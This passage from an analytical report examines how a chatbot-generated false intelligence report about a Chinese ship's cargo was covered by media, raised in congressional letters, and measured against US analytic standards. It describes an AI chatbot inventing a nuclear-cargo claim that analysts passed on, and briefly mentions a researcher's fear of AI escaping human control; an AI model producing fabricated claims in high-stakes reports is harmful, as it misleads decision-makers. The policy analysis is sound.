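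All of this supports buying and installing models quickly much more than it supports trusting their answers quickly. The delays that could lose a race with China last a year or more, but a second analyst could compare a report with the original intercepts in hours or perhaps days. Hegseth could have kept his 30-day limit and still insisted on that check. His position conflicts more seriously with independent testing of each new model, which takes skilled people and time. Most of the informed criticism before September was about this conflict.

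### Warnings before September 2026

The first objections concerned Grok. A day after Hegseth's speech, NPR's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) noted that the chatbot had appeared to praise Hitler the previous July. Grok reached GenAI.mil only at the end of August, so this concern is unrelated to the false report about the ship unless the analyst had access to Grok through the separate deal for classified systems.

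On 25 March, six Democratic senators led by Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a broader complaint in letters to six technology companies. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements* (2026), they called rapid adoption of commercial AI "a legitimate objective", but found the strategy "conspicuously silent" on governance and criticized its disregard for testing and legal oversight. The criticism is largely fair, since the strategy mentions testing mainly as something to speed up. But the senators' most pointed questions were about autonomous weapons and surveillance, and they did not mention intelligence reports.

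In a letter of 6 July, Warren called the speed of adoption "alarming" when the Pentagon had given no meaningful details about its safeguards. She noted that the only evidence of success it offered was the number of users and prompts. Her questions included two about accuracy, asking how the department validated AI-generated targeting information and what tests it ran to compare models for a particular use. She asked for answers by 20 July.

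The military also had doubts about AI. In May Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Florida that troops had "to be very careful" about how they brought AI into the use of lethal force. SOCPAC is part of Bradley's command, although the Indo-Pacific Command directs its operations. He may have known about the false report on the ship when he spoke, but nothing in Toropin's account suggests he was alluding to it, and his warning would have been reasonable regardless. His staff described AI mostly as a way to save time on routine tasks.

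Kane and Chaudhry gave the most detailed warning on 18 August, a month before CNN's story. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but both writers welcomed the removal of old barriers as "long overdue". They complained that the Pentagon had not built the capacity to find out whether its new tools worked. The testing office, which Hegseth had halved, had since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list, and the office for responsible AI had lost staff just as it began to write clearer testing procedures. The Pentagon therefore relied heavily on benchmarks from the companies selling the models.

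They also cited HalluLens, a test on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those figures are a poor guide to the analyst's situation because the test came out in 2025 and its short questions require models to answer from memory, while the analyst gave the chatbot material to work from. Kane and Chaudhry make a stronger argument about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Their example is the Patriot air defense system, which had been tested for decades. In 2003, it shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members, after operators had learned to trust it.

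They expected the disaster to be "a strike on a building the model confidently misidentified", approved by someone trained to move fast. The ship episode had happened by then, but the public did not yet know about it.

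## How did news outlets come to blame Hegseth?

CNN presented Hegseth's AI strategy as background to the false report, not as its cause. The headline on Lillis and Cohen's story mentioned only a close call after the military used AI. By 6:22 p.m. that day, about five and a half hours after the story came out, the Daily Beast had published Ornedo's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (2026), which blamed the strategy. The Daily Beast is a left-leaning news site that is strongly critical of the Trump administration, and "Pentagon Pete" is its mocking name for Hegseth. Most other outlets blamed the technology.

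### From one source's remark to a headline

The phrase "almost started a war" comes from one of CNN's unnamed sources. In the passage that Slashdot reprinted, the source was talking about the false report. The Daily Beast used the phrase, or a version of it, in four places.

| Where | Wording | What nearly caused a war | Who is credited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN's story | It "almost started a war" | The false report | One source |
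| Daily Beast, headline | "Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China" | Hegseth's strategy | Nobody |
| Daily Beast, summary line | "The Defense Department's AI frenzy 'almost started a war,' insiders revealed" | The department's enthusiasm for AI | "Insiders" |
| Daily Beast, first sentence | "Pete Hegseth's flawed artificial intelligence push nearly led the U.S. military into war" | Hegseth's push | CNN's report |
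| Daily Beast, second paragraph | "the report, which 'almost started a war'" | The false report | Nobody directly |

The Daily Beast kept the source's words in its summary line but changed their subject, so readers would think that people inside the government had accused the whole department of nearly starting a war through its excitement about AI. It also turned one source into several "insiders". The headline has no quotation marks, so it presents the claim as the Daily Beast's own. Adding "With China" was fair, because CNN's next sentence was about the risk of armed conflict between the US and China.

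The Daily Beast's first sentence is the hardest to defend because it says CNN "revealed" that Hegseth's push was to blame. CNN revealed a false report and a planned boarding. The Daily Beast added the word "flawed" and the causal claim. Ornedo got the subject right in the second paragraph, but she wrote that officials had found the report "entirely false", which was one source's description in CNN's story. Editors usually write headlines and summary lines, so she may not have chosen those.

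None of the sources quoted in the coverage blamed Hegseth's strategy for the false report, but the Daily Beast presented that link as something CNN's sources had disclosed. The Daily Beast could reply that its headline is shorthand. If the strategy made people too trusting of chatbots, it was partly responsible for a mistake that came from trusting one, which is a reasonable opinion and may be right.

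### What support did the Daily Beast offer?

Most of the evidence in the article came from CNN. The most relevant was a remark by Zachary Cohen, one of the two CNN reporters, on *CNN News Central* that Friday. By Ornedo's account, Cohen said sources described Hegseth as encouraging AI "in just about every facet of the U.S. military". CNN's written story had attributed a similar push to "officials" across the military and the intelligence community, some of whom do not work for Hegseth. If Ornedo's paraphrase is accurate, the shift from officials in general to Hegseth had already begun on CNN's broadcast.

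Cohen's remark is almost certainly true, because Hegseth wrote to the whole workforce in December telling people to use AI immediately. But roughly three million people got the same encouragement, so that encouragement doesn't explain why one SOCPAC analyst accepted a wrong answer about a ship.

Cohen also quoted a source who complained of "no real guidance for how having a human in the loop" would prevent civilian deaths or fratricide (killing one's own troops). A human in the loop is a person who checks or approves a machine's output before it is used. The complaint was about choosing targets and only partly applies to the false report on the ship. People handled that report at every stage, so a rule that merely required a human somewhere in the process would have made no difference. The analyst missed the error, and officials later caught it.

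Ornedo then quoted the Pentagon's announcement of the AI Acceleration Strategy. Hegseth released the strategy before the ship episode, so it could have contributed. CNN had also mentioned the strategy and, according to The Jerusalem Post, quoted its promise to give leading AI models to three million personnel "at all classification levels". The strategy probably didn't supply the chatbot in the ship episode, because GenAI.mil was still limited to unclassified work that spring. But readers who see that promise beside a story about a chatbot working with secret intercepts will naturally assume that it did.

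The article's other main support is CNN's reporting that AI adoption was decentralized. Sources told CNN that different parts of the government used different tools, with no single set of standards for verifying their output. This can count against Hegseth, who told everyone to use AI and could have set a common standard for his own department. It can also count in his favor, because if each organization picked its own tools and safety procedures, the procedure that failed may have been SOCPAC's. Schuler added that the Pentagon did have general principles, which required military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable and made personnel responsible for using appropriate judgment.

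Two other quotations that Ornedo took from CNN criticize the tools without mentioning Hegseth. One source said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." A former senior US official said that the government's internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, it matters less whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one, because both would make similar mistakes.

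The facts in the Daily Beast's article came from CNN and the Pentagon's announcement. The outlet inferred that these facts made a case against Hegseth's strategy, and reported that inference as news.

### How did other outlets assign blame?

Some outlets mentioned Hegseth alongside the error without claiming that he caused it. Raw Story, another left-leaning site, reported at 2:07 p.m. that the scare "comes as" the Pentagon races to embed AI into everything, following Hegseth's push in January. Schuler used the same two words at gCaptain less than 90 minutes later. Reporters like this phrase because it lets them imply a connection without specifying it. Raw Story also ran a photograph of Hegseth at the top of the page and cited an Army general's warning that AI had caused a "tenfold" increase in vulnerabilities on the Pentagon's networks, a security problem that has little to do with misreading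 a ship's cargo. Nothing suggests that Ornedo relied on either article, but both show how little rewording it took to turn CNN's background paragraphs into an accusation.

The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, published an article from the news agency AFP that did not mention Hegseth. AFP connected the episode to that month's argument over AI safety, in which a researcher had resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could escape human control. In its summary line, the newspaper blamed the analyst for misidentifying the cargo, but in the article it blamed the chatbot.

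Townhall, which describes itself as a leading conservative site, published Bolt's *A False Intelligence Report Nearly Started a War With China* (2026) the same afternoon, with a summary line about the limits of "autonomous systems". That is an odd description of this chatbot, since a person asked it a question, accepted the answer and then used AI again to write it up.

Technology sites also focused on the technology. The summary line of Campbell's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (2026), in Engadget, said the United States nearly attacked the ship, although CNN described plans to board it. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* called the error a hallucination. Three days after CNN's story, Greenbaum's *How An AI Chatbot Seemingly 'Almost Started A War'* (2026), in BGR, presented the incident as a lesson about hallucinations.

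| Outlet | Type | Headline | What the headline blames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN, Lillis and Cohen | US news network | "US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report" | The military's use of AI |
| Raw Story | Left-leaning news site | "US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war' inventing nuclear smuggling threat" | The chatbot |
| gCaptain, Schuler | Shipping news site | "AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship" | An AI error |
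| The Straits Times | Singapore newspaper | "Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship" | Flawed intelligence |
| Townhall, Bolt | Conservative news site | "… Nearly Started a War With China and Exposed the Limits of AI" | A false report and the limits of AI |
| Daily Beast, Ornedo | Left-leaning news site | "Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China" | Hegseth's strategy |
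| Engadget, Campbell | Technology site | "AI almost led the US military to start a war with China" | AI |
| The Jerusalem Post | Israeli newspaper | "'Entirely false' AI-generated intelligence report 'almost started a war' with China" | The false report |
| Slashdot | Technology forum | "Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War With China" | Fake intelligence from AI |
| TechSpot | Technology site | "An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China" | A hallucination |
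| BGR, Greenbaum | Technology site | "How An AI Chatbot Seemingly 'Almost Started A War'" | The chatbot |

Of these eleven headlines, only the Daily Beast's points to Hegseth. The Jerusalem Post came closest to doing the same, with a subheading about his push for more AI, but the text below it summarized CNN's background. Eight of the headlines mention war, so the claim about war, which the public evidence does not support, spread much further than the claim about Hegseth.

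Politics probably explains some of the difference between the Daily Beast and Townhall, but it can't explain all of it, because Raw Story also leans left and blamed the chatbot in its headline. One Townhall article isn't enough to show how conservative media generally treated the story.

### First reactions from journalists and a former officer

Raw Story's *‘Truly alarming’* (2026), published at 6:02 p.m. on the day of CNN's story, gathered early responses from social media. It describes a backlash of "alarm and outrage" but quotes only six people, three of whom work for CNN. None of the six mentions Hegseth in the quoted remarks.

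Patty Nieberg, a reporter at the military news site Task & Purpose, wrote that AI would not directly kill people yet. She thought deaths would come because "people are too lazy to check and an AI algorithm made something up". Her response fits the known facts best of all the early reactions, since the analyst passed on a wrong answer and other people prepared to act on it before anybody looked closely. But "lazy" is a guess. CNN's account doesn't explain why the analyst missed the error, and hardworking people can also trust a machine too much, especially when they are short of time. Her view doesn't clear Hegseth either, because leaders influence how much time their staff spend on checking.

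Travis Akers, a retired Navy intelligence officer, blamed the institution. "The Pentagon is an absolute wreck," he wrote. "Pure incompetence at every turn." His background is relevant, but he gave no reasons in the post, so it adds little evidence.

The others reacted mainly to the politics. Aaron Blake of CNN paired the story with a Pentagon post promising that the country "will continue to be AI dominant", and Alex Ward of The Wall Street Journal called it "Not the best natsec day" for the administration. Jim Sciutto, a CNN anchor, found the story "truly alarming".

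His colleague Jake Tapper shared it alongside Trump's announcement that CNN's reporters would be barred from the White House, and wrote that he was not sure which news stories had "so distressed the president". Raw Story took this as an apparent attempt to connect the two, but Tapper's post doesn't show that the ship story led to the ban. The timing may still have affected how people read CNN's reporting, because the open conflict between the network and the president made it easy to treat a story about an intelligence failure as a story about the administration.

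### Earlier criticism and the case for the defense

Critics had already described a reckless AI rush in print before anyone outside the government knew about the ship. On 7 September the progressive site Foreign Policy In Focus published Michael Aaron Cody's *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026). Responding to the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, Cody complained that adopting "Corporate AI" was eroding discipline. On 16 September critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI might make targeting too fast for people to check, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

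Two days later, CNN reported something close to what these critics had warned about, and they deserve some credit for that. But their warnings also provided a ready-made explanation, and the Daily Beast used it without showing that a general policy of using more AI had led to this particular analyst's mistake.

The coverage did include Hegseth's side of the argument. CNN reported officials' view that the United States must not fall behind in AI in case it one day has to fight China. According to The Jerusalem Post, CNN also reported the argument that AI can speed up battlefield decisions, such as which targets to strike. On the ship, a Defense Department official told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations, so the accusation against Hegseth went unanswered that day.

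Within a week, the Pentagon's top AI officer made a broader case, responding to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That answers people who want a slowdown, but it is a weaker answer to Nieberg. The Pentagon could meet Nieberg's complaint by having someone check a chatbot's claims before they go into an intelligence report, however fast the models improve. The figure of two million users shows that the push got people to use AI, but not whether they checked its output.

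## How did Congress, the Pentagon and Beijing respond in September and October 2026?

Three Democratic senators called for an investigation of the ship episode within about a day of CNN's story. In late October, two House Democrats raised it in a letter to President Trump that was mainly about his reported use of a chatbot. The Pentagon declined to discuss the episode, and a White House official responding to the House letter addressed only record-keeping.

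### The senators' letter

Senators Mark Warner of Virginia, Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The letter is dated 19 September, according to Targeted News Service, which circulates congressional documents. *Demokrat Senatörlerden Yapay Zeka Hatalarına Soruşturma Çağrısı* (Kalaycı, 2026) had summarized it for Turkish readers by about 2 p.m. Washington time that day.

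The senators had little time to investigate and relied on the press. In their letter, quoted at length in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they cite "public reports" and describe the ship case as one of "potential AI-hallucination". IANS, an Indian news agency, noted that the material the senators released did not independently establish the failures. The letter shows that senior Democrats took CNN's story seriously, but doesn't confirm it.

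Warner's reliance on public reports is a little surprising, because he is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The committee regularly receives classified briefings, and the law requires the executive branch to inform it of significant intelligence failures. Perhaps nobody had told Warner about the ship, or he knew and could not say so in public. Officials may also have decided that an error they caught in time was not significant. The extracts contain no complaint that the committee had not been informed.

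Of the other two signers, Reed is the ranking member (the most senior minority-party member) of the Armed Services Committee, which drafts the annual defense policy bill. Coons holds the same position on the Appropriations subcommittee that drafts the Pentagon's budget. But Republicans controlled the Senate, so none of the three could call a committee hearing or issue a subpoena on his own. Asking for an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a department or agency, was probably the strongest step they could take that weekend.

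They criticized Hegseth more carefully than the Daily Beast did. They said recent events had given them "growing concern" that agencies under Hegseth and Clayton had "prioritized acceleration of AI capability adoption and 'experimentation' over effective governance". They wanted investigators to examine the errors, but did not say that the AI Acceleration Strategy had caused the false report. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* is similarly cautious, describing a concern that these priorities may have led to faulty operations.

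The senators were referring to the administration's revocation of NSM-25, the 2024 memorandum on AI, and to Hegseth's strategy, which they fairly described as treating governance requirements as obstacles to adopting AI faster. They also criticized the Pentagon's "harassment" of an AI company, clearly Anthropic, over autonomous weapons, although that dispute had little to do with the ship.

The senators thought AI had "appropriate applications" in intelligence analysis and did not ask the government to stop using it there. They wanted tradecraft standards, the rules on sourcing, uncertainty and reasoning that analysts must follow, to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No set of rules can guarantee this, and analysts also make mistakes without chatbots, as American intelligence did about the cargo of the Yinhe in 1993. A more practical standard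 would require a person to check each important claim from a chatbot against the original material. The senators added, more persuasively, that accuracy matters most when a report might lead to action against "a nuclear-armed adversary". An office that can't check everything thoroughly should at least check the reports that could send armed troops onto a Chinese ship.

### What the senators wanted investigated

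By IANS's account, the senators wanted inspectors general to do the following:

- examine the ship episode and a US strike on the Iranian city of Minab, in which an AI targeting system had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data
- determine whether other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting had occurred without the public learning of them
- disclose more of their eventual findings to the public

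The second request may be too narrow. It is about targeting, which means choosing what to attack, but the false report about the ship came from an analyst who asked a chatbot about cargo. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. An inspector general who followed the request literally could look for other mistaken strikes but not for other false intelligence reports.

The senators also wrote that AI targeting platforms had "repeatedly generated spurious outputs". The ship episode doesn't support that claim, because nothing in CNN's account suggests that the chatbot was a targeting platform. The senators probably grouped the episode with the Minab strike partly because Bloomberg published an investigation of the strike on the same day as CNN's story.

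An inspector general with full access could answer many of the questions that CNN could not. Investigators could read the false report, interview the analyst and the officials who caught the error, and learn what the ship was carrying. They could also find out whether anyone else at SOCPAC reviewed the report before it went out.

The senators asked Hegseth and Clayton for unrestricted access because the law does not guarantee it. A defense secretary can stop his inspector general from pursuing an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence if the secretary decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must then inform Congress within 30 days. So the senators were partly asking Hegseth not to block an inquiry that might embarrass him. The Director of National Intelligence has a similar power over the inspector general for the intelligence agencies.

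Reed had made a similar request in March 2025, when he and Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to examine Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss strikes in Yemen. The inspector general opened a review about a week later and published the results in December, some eight months after the request. At that pace, a review of the ship episode would finish in about May 2027. But unlike the 2025 request, the letter about the ship had no Republican signatures.

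Even a completed review might tell the public very little. In February 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general finished an evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Project Maven, an important use of AI in intelligence, and classified the report. The office listed the evaluation in a July 2026 notice, so the public knows it took place but not what investigators concluded. A report on the ship episode would have to discuss signals intelligence, so it could easily be classified too, unless the inspector general also prepared a public version.

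It is unclear whether any inspector general has opened a review of the ship episode. The Pentagon's inspector general often announces new evaluations publicly, as it did in July.

### The letter to Trump

The ship came up again in a 28 October letter to Trump from Jamie Raskin of Maryland and Robert Garcia of California, the ranking members of the House Judiciary and Oversight committees. Politico was the first to obtain the letter, which is mostly about Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok. House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump’s* (2026), the official press release, mentions Grok and Venezuela in its headline but does not mention the ship.

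The letter followed a TIME report of 1 October that Trump had spent hours questioning Grok during a meeting with Musk in December 2025. He reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro a few weeks later. AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

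Raskin and Garcia complained that by consulting Grok but not Congress, Trump had brought a "demonstrably error-prone" technology into decisions about war. Their first example of such an error, in the text published by House Judiciary Democrats (2026), was the false report on the Chinese ship. It is a reasonable example of the general danger, because CNN reported that forces prepared to act on a chatbot's mistake. But as AFP points out, neither the ship incident nor the strike on the Iranian school in Minab shows that Grok had a role in those military decisions.

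The two congressmen also claimed more than their evidence supported. They wrote that intercepting the ship "could have easily precipitated a war with China", although China responded to comparable incidents with protests rather than force. They called the error "not an isolated or aberrational mistake", citing the school strike. The claim by CNN's sources that similar errors had happened before would have been more relevant. Nearly six weeks after CNN published its story, the letter's footnotes still cited no other source for what happened with the ship.

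In the passage about the ship, the congressmen blame Trump for relying on AI and for the "myriad blunders" of his administration. They don't mention Hegseth or his AI strategy there, though elsewhere in the letter they criticize him for sending information about upcoming strikes to his wife, brother and personal lawyer over unsecured channels. The false report could be used against either man because the public knows so little about who was responsible for it.

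### The request for a briefing

Raskin and Garcia requested a closed-door briefing by 5 p.m. on 11 November (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). The topics they wanted it to cover included the White House's rules for keeping chatbot conversations, its contracts with AI companies, its security safeguards and any past chatbot incidents that had raised concerns (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). According to AFP, they also asked about restrictions on entering classified information.

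A White House official told Politico that the White House "preserves all required records in accordance with the law", according to *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* (Kimmins, 2026). The official did not say which conversations the White House considers required records, which is the main point in dispute. The quoted reply does not concern the ship. It is not clear whether the briefing took place.

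The congressmen based their demand on the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes the official records of a president and his staff public property. *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* (Dille, 2026) discusses what this could mean for Trump. The act does not cover an analyst in Hawaii, whose work falls under separate rules for federal agencies. Wilkinson reports that the National Archives advises agencies to keep AI exchanges as records if the agencies rely on them to make decisions or conduct official business. Agencies decide for themselves which exchanges qualify.

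The analyst's conversation with the chatbot seems to meet it easily, since the answer went into an official report. A saved copy would be some of the best evidence about the error, because it could show how the secret intercepts reached the chatbot and where the answer went wrong. The House letter asked Trump to preserve conversations from his own office, so it did not cover this one.

The request may be more effective in 2027. Cortellessa noted that Raskin and Garcia would be in line to chair their committees if Democrats won the House in November. Reuters reported a Democratic midterm victory by 5 November, so both men should be able to issue subpoenas from January. Garcia's committee can investigate almost any part of the government and could ask the Pentagon about the ship directly, though the Armed Services and Intelligence committees have more experience with such classified material.

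### Republicans and a bipartisan bill

No Republican signed either letter. Kalaycı places the senators' letter in a wider debate in which Democrats were calling for more AI regulation, while Trump and the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, warned that the United States could lose its race with China if it slowed development. Those warnings, which were about AI in general, are a reason to keep developing better models, but they don't address the senators' complaint about governance.

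Some senators from both parties wanted more oversight of military AI. On 8 October, Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* on a bill that would direct the defense secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The bill concerns the most advanced commercial models, known as frontier models, that the department already uses.

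The bill came out less than three weeks after CNN's story, but its sponsors may have started work on it well before that. If companies had to report serious faults in their models, the Pentagon might learn sooner which ones tend to misread documents or combine unrelated facts. But voluntary guidance for companies would not require a military analyst to check a model's answer before putting it into a report. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

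### The Pentagon's answer

The Pentagon responded publicly through the official in Ornedo's article, who said the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations. By using the word "alleged," the department neither confirmed nor denied that the operation existed.

There are good reasons for such a policy. Confirming the report could reveal what the United States had intercepted, and identifying the ship could start the dispute with China that the officials had avoided. Also, if a department denies false stories but refuses to comment on true ones, people soon learn that a refusal means the story is true.

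But the policy does not explain why the Pentagon could not discuss its rules. Without confirming anything about a ship, the Pentagon could have said whether analysts must disclose their use of AI, whether a second person must check the result and whether either requirement had changed since the spring. Hegseth could have answered the Daily Beast's charge by pointing to a rule the analyst had broken, if there was one, but the official's statement mentions no such rule.

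### Beijing's position

The IANS, AFP and Wilkinson articles about the two letters quote no Chinese official. Beijing had less to protest than it did after the capture of the Touska, because nobody had boarded this ship and CNN did not name it. China demanded an apology over the Yinhe after inspectors had publicly cleared its cargo. A similar demand in September 2026 would have relied on anonymous American sources describing an operation the Pentagon had not acknowledged.

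China had something to gain from the story, because it supports the argument that American forces in the region are reckless. But Beijing may have had the same diplomatic reasons for restraint as in the spring. If Chinese officials worked out which ship was involved, they could have complained privately.

### Did the Pentagon change its pace?

The Pentagon's top AI officer made the remark about "unilateral disarmament" within a week of CNN's story, though not necessarily in reply to it. The remark suggests that the department did not intend to slow its AI push. Any tighter rules for intelligence reports might appear only in classified guidance.

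In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI. As of February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The Pentagon had given the office this job in 2022, so it was still short-staffed more than three years later.

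The GAO's figure is stronger evidence than anything in the two letters because it comes from an audit of the department rather than from press reports. It describes the situation shortly before or around the start of the war, so it does not show how the Pentagon responded to the error. Seven more people probably would not have caught one false report in Hawaii, since an office of that size could not read every intelligence product in the military. But they might have helped write a common standard for checking AI output, which CNN's sources said the government lacked.

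## What standards must a US intelligence report meet?

US intelligence agencies' rules for written analysis long predate chatbots, and most of them apply however an analyst produces a report. The two main ones come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which leads the Intelligence Community, a group of agencies that includes the CIA and the National Security Agency. *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Directive 203, covers how analysts should reason and express their conclusions. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or Directive 206, covers how they should cite their sources. SOCPAC is not a member of the Intelligence Community, but a Pentagon instruction extends Directive 203 to analysts at military commands, with some room for judgment.

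### Raw reports and finished analysis

A raw intelligence report records what a source said. A finished analysis draws a conclusion, usually from several raw reports and some public information. Suppose American eavesdroppers intercept a call in which a trader says a ship is carrying pumps. A raw report would record that statement. An analyst's conclusion that the pumps were for a nuclear program would be finished analysis, because the trader never said it.

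Raw reports and finished analyses normally go through different reviews. Before releasing a raw report, an agency checks that the text matches what the source said, describes how the source could know it and doesn't expose the source. It doesn't have to decide at this stage whether the source was right. A supervisor and colleagues who know the subject normally check a finished analysis for flaws in its reasoning, and other agencies may get a chance to object. This review can take months for a major estimate, but an urgent warning may get only a quick look from one supervisor.

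Treating a raw report as established fact can be disastrous. Before the Iraq war, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated about 100 raw reports from an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile factories for biological weapons. He had made the factories up. In October 2002, analysts relied on his claims to conclude in a major estimate that Iraq had such factories. After that failure and the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed a law in 2004 that created ODNI and required it to ensure that finished analysis met proper standards.

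The report on the Chinese ship was in substance finished analysis, because it drew a conclusion about the cargo from a mix of sources. It is unclear which format the analyst asked the AI to use. A raw report's format would have been more misleading, because readers could have thought that an informant or someone on an intercepted call had mentioned nuclear components.

The two directives contain little about review before release. ODNI defines a disseminated analytic product in the glossary of Directive 206 as one that the agency has "reviewed or validated", but doesn't specify who must do this or how. Directive 203 makes the head of each agency responsible for the quality of its analysis and requires regular evaluations of it, mainly to improve training and later work. Such an evaluation might well find a bad report, but probably only after officers had acted on it.

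### Directive 203 on reasoning and uncertainty

James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the current version of Directive 203 in January 2015. The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also follow nine tradecraft standards, four of which matter most for a report like the one on the ship.

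Analysts should identify the sources and methods behind a judgment and disclose anything that affects their reliability, such as the age of the information, gaps in it, possible deception, or whether a source was in a position to know.

Analysts should also explain the uncertainty in each major judgment by giving its likelihood and their confidence in the basis for it. Someone who has examined a fair coin can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. Someone who has heard a single rumor about a ship's cargo might also put the chance it is true at 50%, but with low confidence, because one new fact could change the estimate completely. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers could confuse them.

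For likelihood, they must use the words on this scale:

| Likelihood | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

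The scale has no term for complete certainty, and some of its ordinary words cover a wider range of probabilities than readers may expect. An analyst who calls a nuclear cargo "unlikely" may think there is a 40% chance of it, which a commander would probably want to take into account.

Analysts must also separate evidence from assumptions and judgments. If someone mentions pumps in an intercepted call, the call is evidence. The belief that the caller meant the pumps on a particular ship is an assumption, and the conclusion that the ship is supplying a weapons program is a judgment. When an argument depends on an assumption, analysts should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

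Finally, analysts should consider alternative explanations, especially when the evidence is uncertain or when an improbable event would have serious effects. Both conditions applied to the suspected nuclear cargo on the Chinese ship.

The other five standards call for relevance to the reader, clear logic, an explanation of any change from earlier judgments, accuracy and useful visuals. Under the accuracy standard, ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so they can't meet the rules by hedging everything.

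ODNI reapproved Directive 203 in June 2023. Since 2015, technical amendments have changed the position of ODNI's analytic ombuds, who handles complaints about bias and poor standards, and have required annual training for analysts. There is no sign that either directive was revised in 2025 or 2026. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* listed both in April 2026, and the archived copy from July still included them, so they were apparently in force during the ship episode. However, both copies carried a notice that the intelligence community's policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction".

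### Directive 206 on citing sources

Directive 206 sets citation rules much like those of an academic journal. Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The note must identify who produced the information and when, and give enough detail for a reader with the right clearance to find the original. Analysts should cite the most original source available in a usable form, so if a chatbot summarized an intercept, they should cite the report of the intercept rather than the summary.

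Reports must also describe any qualities of a source that affect a particular judgment. ODNI strongly encourages a short overall statement on which sources matter most, where they are weak, and whether they support or contradict each other. In the report on the ship, such a statement could have shown readers whether the nuclear claim came from the manifest, the intercepts or only the combination of the two.

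The directive dates from 22 January 2015 and a supplement on citing open-source information from December 2024, according to a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that collects government documents. The supplement also covers how analysts should document their use of an AI tool, according to Pangea Research, a website about open-source research.

ODNI lets analysts release an urgent report without full sourcing if they can't include it in time, for example because of "time-sensitive or unit-level military operations", but they must reissue the report with its sources within 30 days. A report about a suspicious ship at sea in wartime could easily have qualified. The exception makes sense for a warning of an incoming attack, when waiting for endnotes could get people killed, but it is riskier for a boarding, which may be over long before the 30 days are up.

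When analysts cite a short-lived source, such as a chat transcript, their agency must normally also keep a record of it for at least a year, which could help investigators. The wording fits a conversation with a chatbot, though in 2015 ODNI presumably had chats between people in mind. If SOCPAC followed this rule and the analyst cited the conversation, the record should survive until at least the spring of 2027.

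### Do these rules bind an analyst at SOCPAC?

Directive 203 applies directly only to the Intelligence Community. A Department of Defense instruction, 3115.17, *Management and Oversight of DoD All-Source Analysis* (2016), extends its standards to SOCPAC's analysts. Congress also requires the Director of National Intelligence to give senior military commanders objective intelligence, as the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes, but that duty falls on the director, not on a command's own analysts.

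The instruction applies to every organization in the department, including combatant commands such as Indo-Pacific Command and Special Operations Command, so it covers SOCPAC. Under the instruction, department policy is to conduct all-source analysis, which combines different kinds of intelligence, in line with Directive 203. The Pentagon hasn't withdrawn the instruction under Hegseth. In September 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Instructions*, still included it and listed its last change as September 2020. Because it is an internal rule, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could probably waive it.

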